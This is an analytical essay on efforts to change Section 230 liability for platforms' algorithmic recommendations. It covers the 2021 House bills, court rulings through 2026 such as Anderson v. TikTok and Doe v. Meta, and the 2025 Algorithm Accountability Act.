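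In *Testimony of Rashad Robinson* (2021), Robinson applauded the JAMA and SAFE TECH Acts. In an October 2020 statement, he had called Section 230 critical to a free and open internet where groups like his could organize, but said Congress never meant it as a loophole for billion-dollar companies to trample on civil-rights laws. Steyer approached Section 230 through its effect on children. In December 2020, he and Bruce Reed had published "Why Section 230 Hurts Kids", an article that the House Energy and Commerce Committee staff cited in their memo.

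Franks had doubts about limiting reform to personalized algorithms, but she wanted Section 230 changed. In a January 2021 paper she argued that online abuse silences people whose rights were already under attack. This is a serious answer to the objection that reform would reduce speech, because people are also silenced under the present law. But it does not show which kind of reform would silence fewer people.

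Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, also appeared on the panel about reforming Section 230. But ten weeks later, in *Disinformation, Radicalization, and Algorithmic Amplification*, Kornbluh (2022) called such reform "a blunt instrument" that might suppress important speech and fail to address radicalization. She preferred transparency, codes of conduct and making platforms enforce their terms of service consistently, an approach she compared to the European Union's Digital Services Act. Her priorities were close to those in Haugen's written testimony.

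Wood was the most cautious of the witnesses who were open to reform. In *Written Testimony of Matthew F. Wood* (2021), he said that anyone who wants to let people sue platforms has to answer "sue for what?", because the First Amendment protects a great deal of hateful and false speech. Free Press Action had endorsed none of the four bills. He considered the JAMA Act and H.R. 2154 "far narrower and more promising" than repealing Section 230, but thought the algorithms they covered would be difficult to define. He also disliked size limits because small platforms can do grievous harm, and Herrick's experience with Grindr supports that point.

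Wood preferred to revisit *Zeran*, the decision that gave platforms immunity even after someone had notified them of harmful content. Under his approach, a platform could be liable as a distributor if it knowingly spread unlawful material, whether or not it used an algorithm. Its use of an algorithm could count as evidence of what it knew. One model was the *PACT Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill under which a platform would lose immunity if a court had found content illegal and the platform failed to remove it within a set number of days of receiving notice.

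Wood did not endorse that bill either, and he conceded that some people would find it too slow to require court action first. It would have been too slow for K.M., whose abuser sent the images before her mother could find a way to contact Instagram. But Wood's approach does not require deciding what counts as personalization, and unlike the JAMA Act, it depends on whether a platform knows that something is unlawful.

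### The same idea in both parties' drafts

Frederick, who had also worked at Facebook, wanted any new law to produce "less censorship". The Washington Times reported that Haugen refused to say whether technology companies should censor Americans' speech. It treated the parties' disagreement over censorship as a major barrier to legislation.

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican, sided with Frederick. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Republicans' *Leader Rodgers* quotes her calling the JAMA Act "a thinly veiled attempt to pressure companies to censor more speech". She pointed out that the bill did not define "severe emotional injury", so a company would have to either censor something that might offend someone or leave it up and fight over it in court. She had no doubt that Democrats meant to silence content that "does not line up with liberal ideology".

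She was right about the missing definition, and fear of lawsuits would have made platforms more cautious. But a platform could have stopped recommending a post without removing it, and the bill had no provision on political viewpoint. She offered no evidence for her claim about the Democrats' motive.

Doyle and Pallone replied that McMorris Rodgers's own discussion draft also removed immunity for algorithmic promotion. The *Preserving Constitutionally Protected Speech Act*, which she led with Jim Jordan, applied only to large social media companies. One clause, quoted in Volokh's testimony, would have removed a company's immunity if it used an algorithm to "amplify, promote, or suggest content" unless the user "knowingly and willfully selects" an algorithm to display it. The clause went further than the JAMA Act in requiring neither a serious injury nor personalization. McMorris Rodgers's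 objection that companies would drop risky content to avoid lawsuits applies to this clause too.

The clause's effect would have depended on what counted as selecting an algorithm. Volokh thought a platform might only have to show each user a button saying "Click here to select our algorithm" and wait for a click, which would be easy to do and would help nobody. He asked whether, if a click was not enough, a platform would have to offer at least two algorithms or explain each one in detail, but the draft left this unspecified. The clause also relied on user choice, which Haugen had told the Senate she distrusted.

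The drafts had a clause in common, but McMorris Rodgers combined hers with measures that Democrats did not want. Her draft would have narrowed the protection in (c)(2) for removing material. It would have protected a large platform for blocking constitutionally protected posts only if the platform reasonably believed they were sexual, violent or harassing. States could then have passed laws against removing posts for their political views. The draft would also have required platforms to explain removals, hear appeals, and report how many of their decisions affected "conservative" and "liberal" accounts.

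Democrats wanted platforms to spread less harmful material, and Republicans wanted them to remove less lawful speech. A joint bill limited to recommendations would not have addressed removal, the Republicans' main complaint. A bill covering both would have exposed platforms to lawsuits for promoting disputed posts and for removing them. On the day of the hearing, *Section 230 Hearing Demonstrates the Deep Partisan Divide on Online Speech Issues* (2021), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, described the parties' approaches as contradictory. McMorris Rodgers also spoke of "drastically different approaches and solutions".

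The Rodgers-Jordan draft was one of 32 that committee Republicans announced in *E&C Republicans Announce Next Phase of Their Effort to Hold Big Tech*. Others would have removed immunity for platforms that knowingly promote or facilitate illegal activity, and for claims based on child exploitation or foreign terrorism. These drafts offered more common ground, since they resembled Goldberg's proposals and the one on terrorism overlapped with H.R. 2154. Republicans had released their drafts in July but had not introduced them as bills, so the committee could not include them in the hearing. Pallone said he was disappointed and called the shared clause on recommendations a place to start, but no joint bill followed in that Congress.

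### Why none of the bills advanced

None of the four bills advanced past the hearing. The committee never marked them up, and they expired when the 117th Congress ended on January 3, 2023. Committees do not have to explain why they did not act on a bill, so any account of the reasons must rely on what people said at the time and on the order of events.

Both parties described their opposing aims at the hearing. These differences mattered more because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats had 50 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The Verge reported that Section 230 bills would likely be "dead in the water" there without Republican support. But Democrats controlled the House and the committee, and could have held a markup without any Republican votes. They probably chose not to spend time on bills that would fail in the Senate, though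 this is an inference. Pallone had said that the parties must work together to pass anything.

Malinowski gave The Verge another reason for the slow progress. He said Congress had largely paused its work on technology while it dealt with President Biden's Build Back Better agenda, and "We had to deal with infrastructure". This is direct evidence from a sponsor, but it explains only the delay before the hearing. He expected Section 230 to be on the agenda throughout 2022. The schedule may not have cleared completely, but the committee found time for other technology bills that year.

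On December 9, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's consumer protection subcommittee held the second of the two hearings. The Benton Institute's *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021) lists the bills it considered, which covered children's design standards, deceptive interfaces, algorithmic transparency and whistleblowers, among other subjects. The same subcommittee met again on March 1, 2022, to consider six bills, including one to ban surveillance advertising. The catalog record of that hearing, *Holding big tech accountable* (2022), includes none of the four Section 230 bills.

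In June 2022 Pallone and McMorris Rodgers introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a national privacy bill that would have limited the data companies could collect and required large companies to assess their algorithms for harm. The committee approved it in July by 53 votes to 2. It never got a floor vote in the House, where Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken Californians' existing protections. Its progress shows that the two leaders could agree on a major technology bill, and that disagreement about Section 230 in particular was a serious obstacle. The privacy bill probably took time and attention that Section 230 might have received, but the sequence of events does not prove it.

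Industry groups, as well as civil-liberties groups, opposed the JAMA Act. The Internet Association's *Statement On Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act* warned that liability for algorithms could disrupt systems that protect people from harmful content. The SIIA, a software industry group, called the bill "extreme". Meta would not comment on particular bills but said it wanted Congress to update the rules. Zuckerberg had suggested giving platforms immunity only if they could show that they had adequate systems for finding illegal content. Critics cited by Gordon said this might suit Meta because smaller companies would find it harder to comply.

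The objections are on record, but there is no record of how they affected the committee. Civil-liberties groups could plausibly have worried Democrats more than industry did, because the groups spoke for people Democrats wanted to protect. There is even less evidence that private lobbying stopped the bills. Companies had a motive to lobby and made some public statements, but that does not show that they changed any member's mind.

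Some members may have preferred to wait for the Supreme Court to rule in *Gonzalez v. Google*. When the subcommittee met, however, the plaintiffs were still asking the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court did not agree to take it until October 3, 2022, three months before the bills expired. Waiting for the Court could have discouraged a late attempt to pass the bills, but it does not explain why they did not advance that spring and summer.

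Republicans won the House in November 2022, Malinowski lost his seat and Doyle retired. McMorris Rodgers became chair of the committee in January 2023. That helps explain why the committee did not return to the Democrats' bills, but not why it had already left them without a vote for over a year. She and Pallone later agreed on a 2024 draft that would have ended all of Section 230's protections unless Congress replaced them within 18 months.

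## Liability for recommendations in the courts and Congress, 2023 to 2026

Seven weeks after the four bills expired, the Supreme Court heard argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The Islamic State had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in its 2015 attacks on Paris. Her relatives sued Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, alleging that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to users. They wanted the Court to hold that Section 230 does not protect targeted recommendations. Just Security's *Mapping the Key Arguments in Supreme Court Amicus Briefs* described the alternative as immunity for platforms only when they perform "traditional editorial functions".

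The Supreme Court avoided Section 230 in its three-page opinion in *Gonzalez v. Google* on May 18, 2023, according to Inside Class Actions' *The U.S. Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The justices had decided a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the same day, and much of the Gonzalez complaint would fail under that decision regardless of what Section 230 meant. The family's lawyers had conceded that the allegations in the two cases were materially identical.

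*Taamneh* arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding and abetting the Islamic State by hosting and recommending its posts. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. He concluded that the companies had not participated in this way, because their software matched the group's posts with users just as it matched all other content.

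H.R. 2154 would have removed immunity for terrorism claims, which Volokh expected to be its main effect. After *Taamneh*, most such claims over ordinary recommendations would fail even without Section 230 immunity. Thomas left room for a suit against a platform that deliberately favored a terrorist group's posts, but ranking by engagement does not do that. The ruling would have weakened the JAMA Act less, which also covered state-law claims, such as negligence, that do not require conscious participation in a crime. A lawyer quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Big Tech Breathes Sigh of Relief After Justices' Terror Rulings* said it was "business as usual" for platforms that target recommendations. For negligence claims, that was true only while courts kept reading Section 230 broadly.

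### Recommendations as the platform's own speech

The next important ruling, *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024, arose from trade groups' challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate content. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to display and in what order. The First Amendment protects those choices, even when software carries them out. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, notes that the majority did not address Section 230.

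Eight weeks later the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, relied on *Moody* in ruling against TikTok. TikTok assembles a feed called the "For You Page" for each user from demographics, past behavior and other data. On that feed it had shown Nylah Anderson, who was ten, videos of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves on camera until they pass out. She tried it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued, and a trial judge had dismissed the case under Section 230.

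In her opinion in *Anderson v. TikTok*, issued on August 27, 2024, Judge Patty Shwartz first noted that Section 230 protects platforms only for information provided by "another". She reasoned that, under *Moody*, a platform that compiles other people's posts through its algorithm is engaging in its own expression. If TikTok's selection is its own speech under the First Amendment, she concluded, the same is true under Section 230, so the statute does not bar a claim over that selection. The court revived the lawsuit but did not find TikTok liable. In a footnote, it suggested that the result might have differed if Nylah had found the video by searching.

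The JAMA Act would probably have lifted the immunity in the same case. It treated a recommended video as third-party content and withdrew the protection only on certain conditions, including a serious injury and a service with enough users. *Anderson* instead puts the recommendation outside Section 230 from the start, so the ruling also applies to small platforms and to plaintiffs with minor injuries. Plaintiffs are worse off under the ruling than under the bill in one respect, because once a court has called a recommendation the platform's own speech, the platform can claim First Amendment protection for it.

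Calvert objects that a constitutional right to arrange other people's posts does not make those posts the platform's own speech under a statute. His is the stronger reading of Section 230. Publishers select and arrange material, and Congress wrote the law because the Prodigy ruling had penalized a service for doing so. If all selection were first-party speech, little of the protection for publishers would remain. The Third Circuit could avoid that result by distinguishing recommending from hosting, but Katzmann had already made that argument in *Force*, and it does not depend on *Moody*.

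*Moody* is also an awkward basis for liability over engagement-based ranking. The majority did not decide whether software that only maximizes engagement expresses anything, as Judge Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit acknowledged in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*. If such software expresses nothing, *Anderson*'s reasoning might not apply to the kind of ranking that Haugen criticized most.

### Rulings that kept the immunity

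The Fourth Circuit disagreed with *Anderson* in *M.P. v. Meta* in February 2025. M.P.'s father was the pastor of a Black church in Charleston where Dylann Roof murdered him and eight other people in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's software had radicalized Roof. Judge Barbara Keenan wrote that M.P.'s state-law claims had a "fatal flaw" because they attacked the way the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content". Judge Allison Rushing dissented in part, arguing that Facebook's recommendations could be its own speech, according to JD Supra's *Social Links*. The majority also found that M.P. had not plausibly alleged that Facebook caused the murders, so the JAMA Act alone would not have saved her case.

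*Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on April 28, 2026, came closest to Haugen's account of Facebook. Two Rohingya women, members of a persecuted, largely Muslim minority in Myanmar, sought at least $150 billion on behalf of a class of victims. They blamed violence against them and their villages on the cycle Haugen had described to the Senate, in which reactions to hateful posts made those posts spread further and encouraged people to write more of them.

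The court held that Meta was immune. Under *Dyroff*, the heroin-forum case, matching users with content is publishing, and Meta's software had not treated posts about the Rohingya differently from any others. But all three judges said that the circuit's precedents had stretched Section 230 too far. Only a larger group of the circuit's judges can overrule those precedents.

The judges disagreed about where the immunity should end. Judge Ryan Nelson thought personalized algorithms departed most clearly from traditional publishing and wanted to wait for a case about one. He described Facebook's 2009 software as too primitive to qualify. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, replied that a recommendation carries the platform's own message whether or not it is personalized, and noted that the complaint alleged some personalization. The JAMA Act, like Nelson, treated personalized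 algorithms differently from others, so it is unclear whether the act would have allowed this lawsuit. Berzon's approach would also deny immunity for ranking by total engagement.

Nelson added that the product-liability claims probably failed anyway, since Facebook might not be a "product" under California law. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

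In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit was still following *Dyroff*. A sex-trafficking victim alleged that Instagram's recommendations connected traffickers with vulnerable users. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026), an opinion that does not set precedent, the court held that Section 230 barred this claim and that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*. The court also held that Section 230 barred her claims that Meta should have verified users' ages and warned them about trafficking. It let her proceed with a claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking, because Meta could improve its reporting tool without necessarily monitoring what people post.

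The Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict. On May 18, 2026, it declined to review a ruling that gave X, formerly Twitter, immunity from some claims over child sexual abuse material, as Mealey's reported in *High Court Won’t Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). Such a refusal sets no precedent and does not mean the justices agree with the ruling.

### Suing over features

In the newer cases, thousands of individuals, school districts and local governments, and nearly every state, have alleged that social media companies designed their services to addict young people. They object to features such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications, and posts that vanish after a day, and most do not sue over particular recommendations. Like the parents in *Lemmon v. Snap*, they argue that the features themselves cause the harm, whatever the content.

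Some state courts have accepted this argument. Massachusetts's highest court ruled on April 10, 2026, that Section 230 did not bar the state's suit over Instagram, because the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not the information published, according to Mealey's report *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). Two weeks later, Nevada's highest court let a similar suit continue.

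In August, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review both decisions. In its petition in the Nevada case, Meta argues that how much to show, for how long and to whom are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's decision to add a section. It also argues that the First Amendment protects these decisions if they belong to Meta and not to its users. Plaintiffs who rely on *Anderson* will have to answer the same point.

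The petition lists eight federal and state courts on Meta's side and four against it. The tally is a useful overview but not very reliable. It places the Fourth Circuit among the four because of a 2022 case about a data company, and leaves out *M.P. v. Meta*, which Meta won in that circuit. It also combines disputes about recommendations with disputes about features such as endless scrolling. On recommendations alone, the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits have sided with platforms and the Third has not.

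Platforms have begun to lose at trial, including losses for Meta and YouTube in California and New Mexico, according to PBS's *Supreme Court rejects Meta's appeal in Vermont social media addiction case*. In the California case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content rather than the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The verdict shows that a jury can accept the distinction between content and design, though an appeals court may reject it.

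Other cases have gone less well for plaintiffs. A teenager known as RKC dropped his suit in July 2026, just before trial. Techdirt, the blog of Masnick and Bode, reported that he had to disclose a question he had asked ChatGPT about his father's remark that the case would make him a million dollars. Masnick is hostile to these lawsuits, and one plaintiff's motives are weak evidence of the motives of thousands of others. Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case* reports that a judge has scheduled the Massachusetts case for a trial without a jury in May 2027.

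The Ninth Circuit has also made it harder for platforms to avoid trials. On August 10, 2026, it refused to hear Meta's early appeal in the federal addiction cases, reasoning that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. About 2,400 suits could proceed. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four states were due to take Meta to trial eight days later, seeking $1.4 trillion.

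Writing for EFF, Cope (2026) argued in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the decision would make services fight long and expensive lawsuits before winning under Section 230. Such lawsuits are a real burden, especially for small companies, and a company that loses a motion to dismiss now generally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. But a judge can still grant that motion, and the ruling does not change which claims Section 230 bars.

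Design suits may give the public some of the internal documents that Goldberg wanted, but they do not replace the JAMA Act. The Massachusetts court allowed the state's claims because the information on Instagram was not the alleged source of the harm. Nylah Anderson's mother could not make that argument because the alleged harm came from the Blackout Challenge, and neither could Wesley Greer's mother, because it came from a dealer's reply.

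### Setting an end date for Section 230

In May 2024, McMorris Rodgers and Pallone proposed a draft bill to end Section 230 on December 31, 2025. They argued that the deadline would force technology companies to work with Congress on a replacement. The subcommittee that had considered the 2021 bills held a hearing on the draft that month, but Congress did not pass it.

The proposal shows that the committee's leaders from both parties had come to dislike the existing law more than they feared losing it. It does not show that they had settled their 2021 disagreement over recommendations and the removal of posts. The draft contained no rule on either subject. It would have postponed the disagreement and left platforms without statutory protection if the parties took too long to resolve it. Republicans might also have gained less than they expected from ending (c)(2), since *Moody* soon confirmed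 that the First Amendment protects many decisions to remove posts.

In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. A repeal would be much broader than the JAMA Act because it would expose a forum to lawsuits even for hosting a post that it never recommended to anyone.

### The Algorithm Accountability Act

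A narrower bill revived the JAMA Act's approach. Senators John Curtis (R-Utah) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act, S. 3193, on November 18, 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Curtis sponsors bipartisan Algorithm Accountability Act*. Rep. Mike Kennedy (R-Utah) sponsored the House version. KJZZ's *Sen. Kelly's bill would target social media algorithms that promote violence, extremism* (2025) reported that the senators had been working together against political violence since the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September.

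The *Algorithm Accountability Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require social media platforms to take reasonable care in designing, training, testing and running algorithms that use personal data to recommend content. The duty would cover bodily injury or death that the company could reasonably foresee and that is at least partly attributable to the algorithm. It would protect users and anyone a user injures.

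| | JAMA Act (2021) | Algorithm Accountability Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A personalized recommendation that materially contributes to an injury | Lack of reasonable care over an algorithm that uses personal data |
| Injuries | Physical or severe emotional | Bodily injury or death |
| Mental state or foresight | Knew or should have known that it was making the recommendation, or made it recklessly | The injury was reasonably foreseeable |
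| New right to sue | No | Yes, including for punitive damages |
| Exempt sorting | Answers to a user's search | Chronological order; initial search results |
| Exempt services | Infrastructure; 5 million or fewer monthly users in 3 of 12 months | Nonprofits; fewer than 1 million registered users; email, messaging, shopping, reviews, music, news and others |

The newer bill corrects several weaknesses of the JAMA Act. Its test for liability includes whether a company could have foreseen the injury, while the JAMA Act's test covered only the recommendation. It leaves out emotional injury, which McMorris Rodgers had complained was undefined, and it protects the chronological feeds that Haugen preferred. It also creates the legal duty that Greer's mother could not establish. She could have argued that a site that steers a man writing about heroin toward heroin groups should foresee an overdose,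 though she would still have had to prove that the site was careless and that its software helped cause his death.

The draft would withdraw (c)(1) from any platform "that violates" the duty, without limiting the loss to the claim or content involved. Read literally, it could strip a company of immunity in an unrelated libel case because of one careless recommendation. The JAMA Act would have withdrawn immunity only for the information recommended. A court would also have to decide whether a platform had been careless before deciding whether it was immune, so a well-drafted complaint would often survive a motion to dismiss.

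The bill tries to protect speech by barring "the Commission" from enforcing the duty according to a user's viewpoint. But the bill relies on private lawsuits for enforcement, and this clause does not restrict private plaintiffs. A jury could still hold a company liable for recommending a lawful political post that later inspired an attack, and the company would cite *Moody* in its defense. The duty is easier to defend where the danger does not depend on anyone's opinion, as with videos that teach children to choke themselves.

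Curtis and Kelly left the removal of posts out of their bill, which avoided the disagreement that had divided the House committee. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore sponsor it together, but the bill offers nothing to members whose main complaint is censorship. In February 2026, the bill's entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025), still listed it as proposed.
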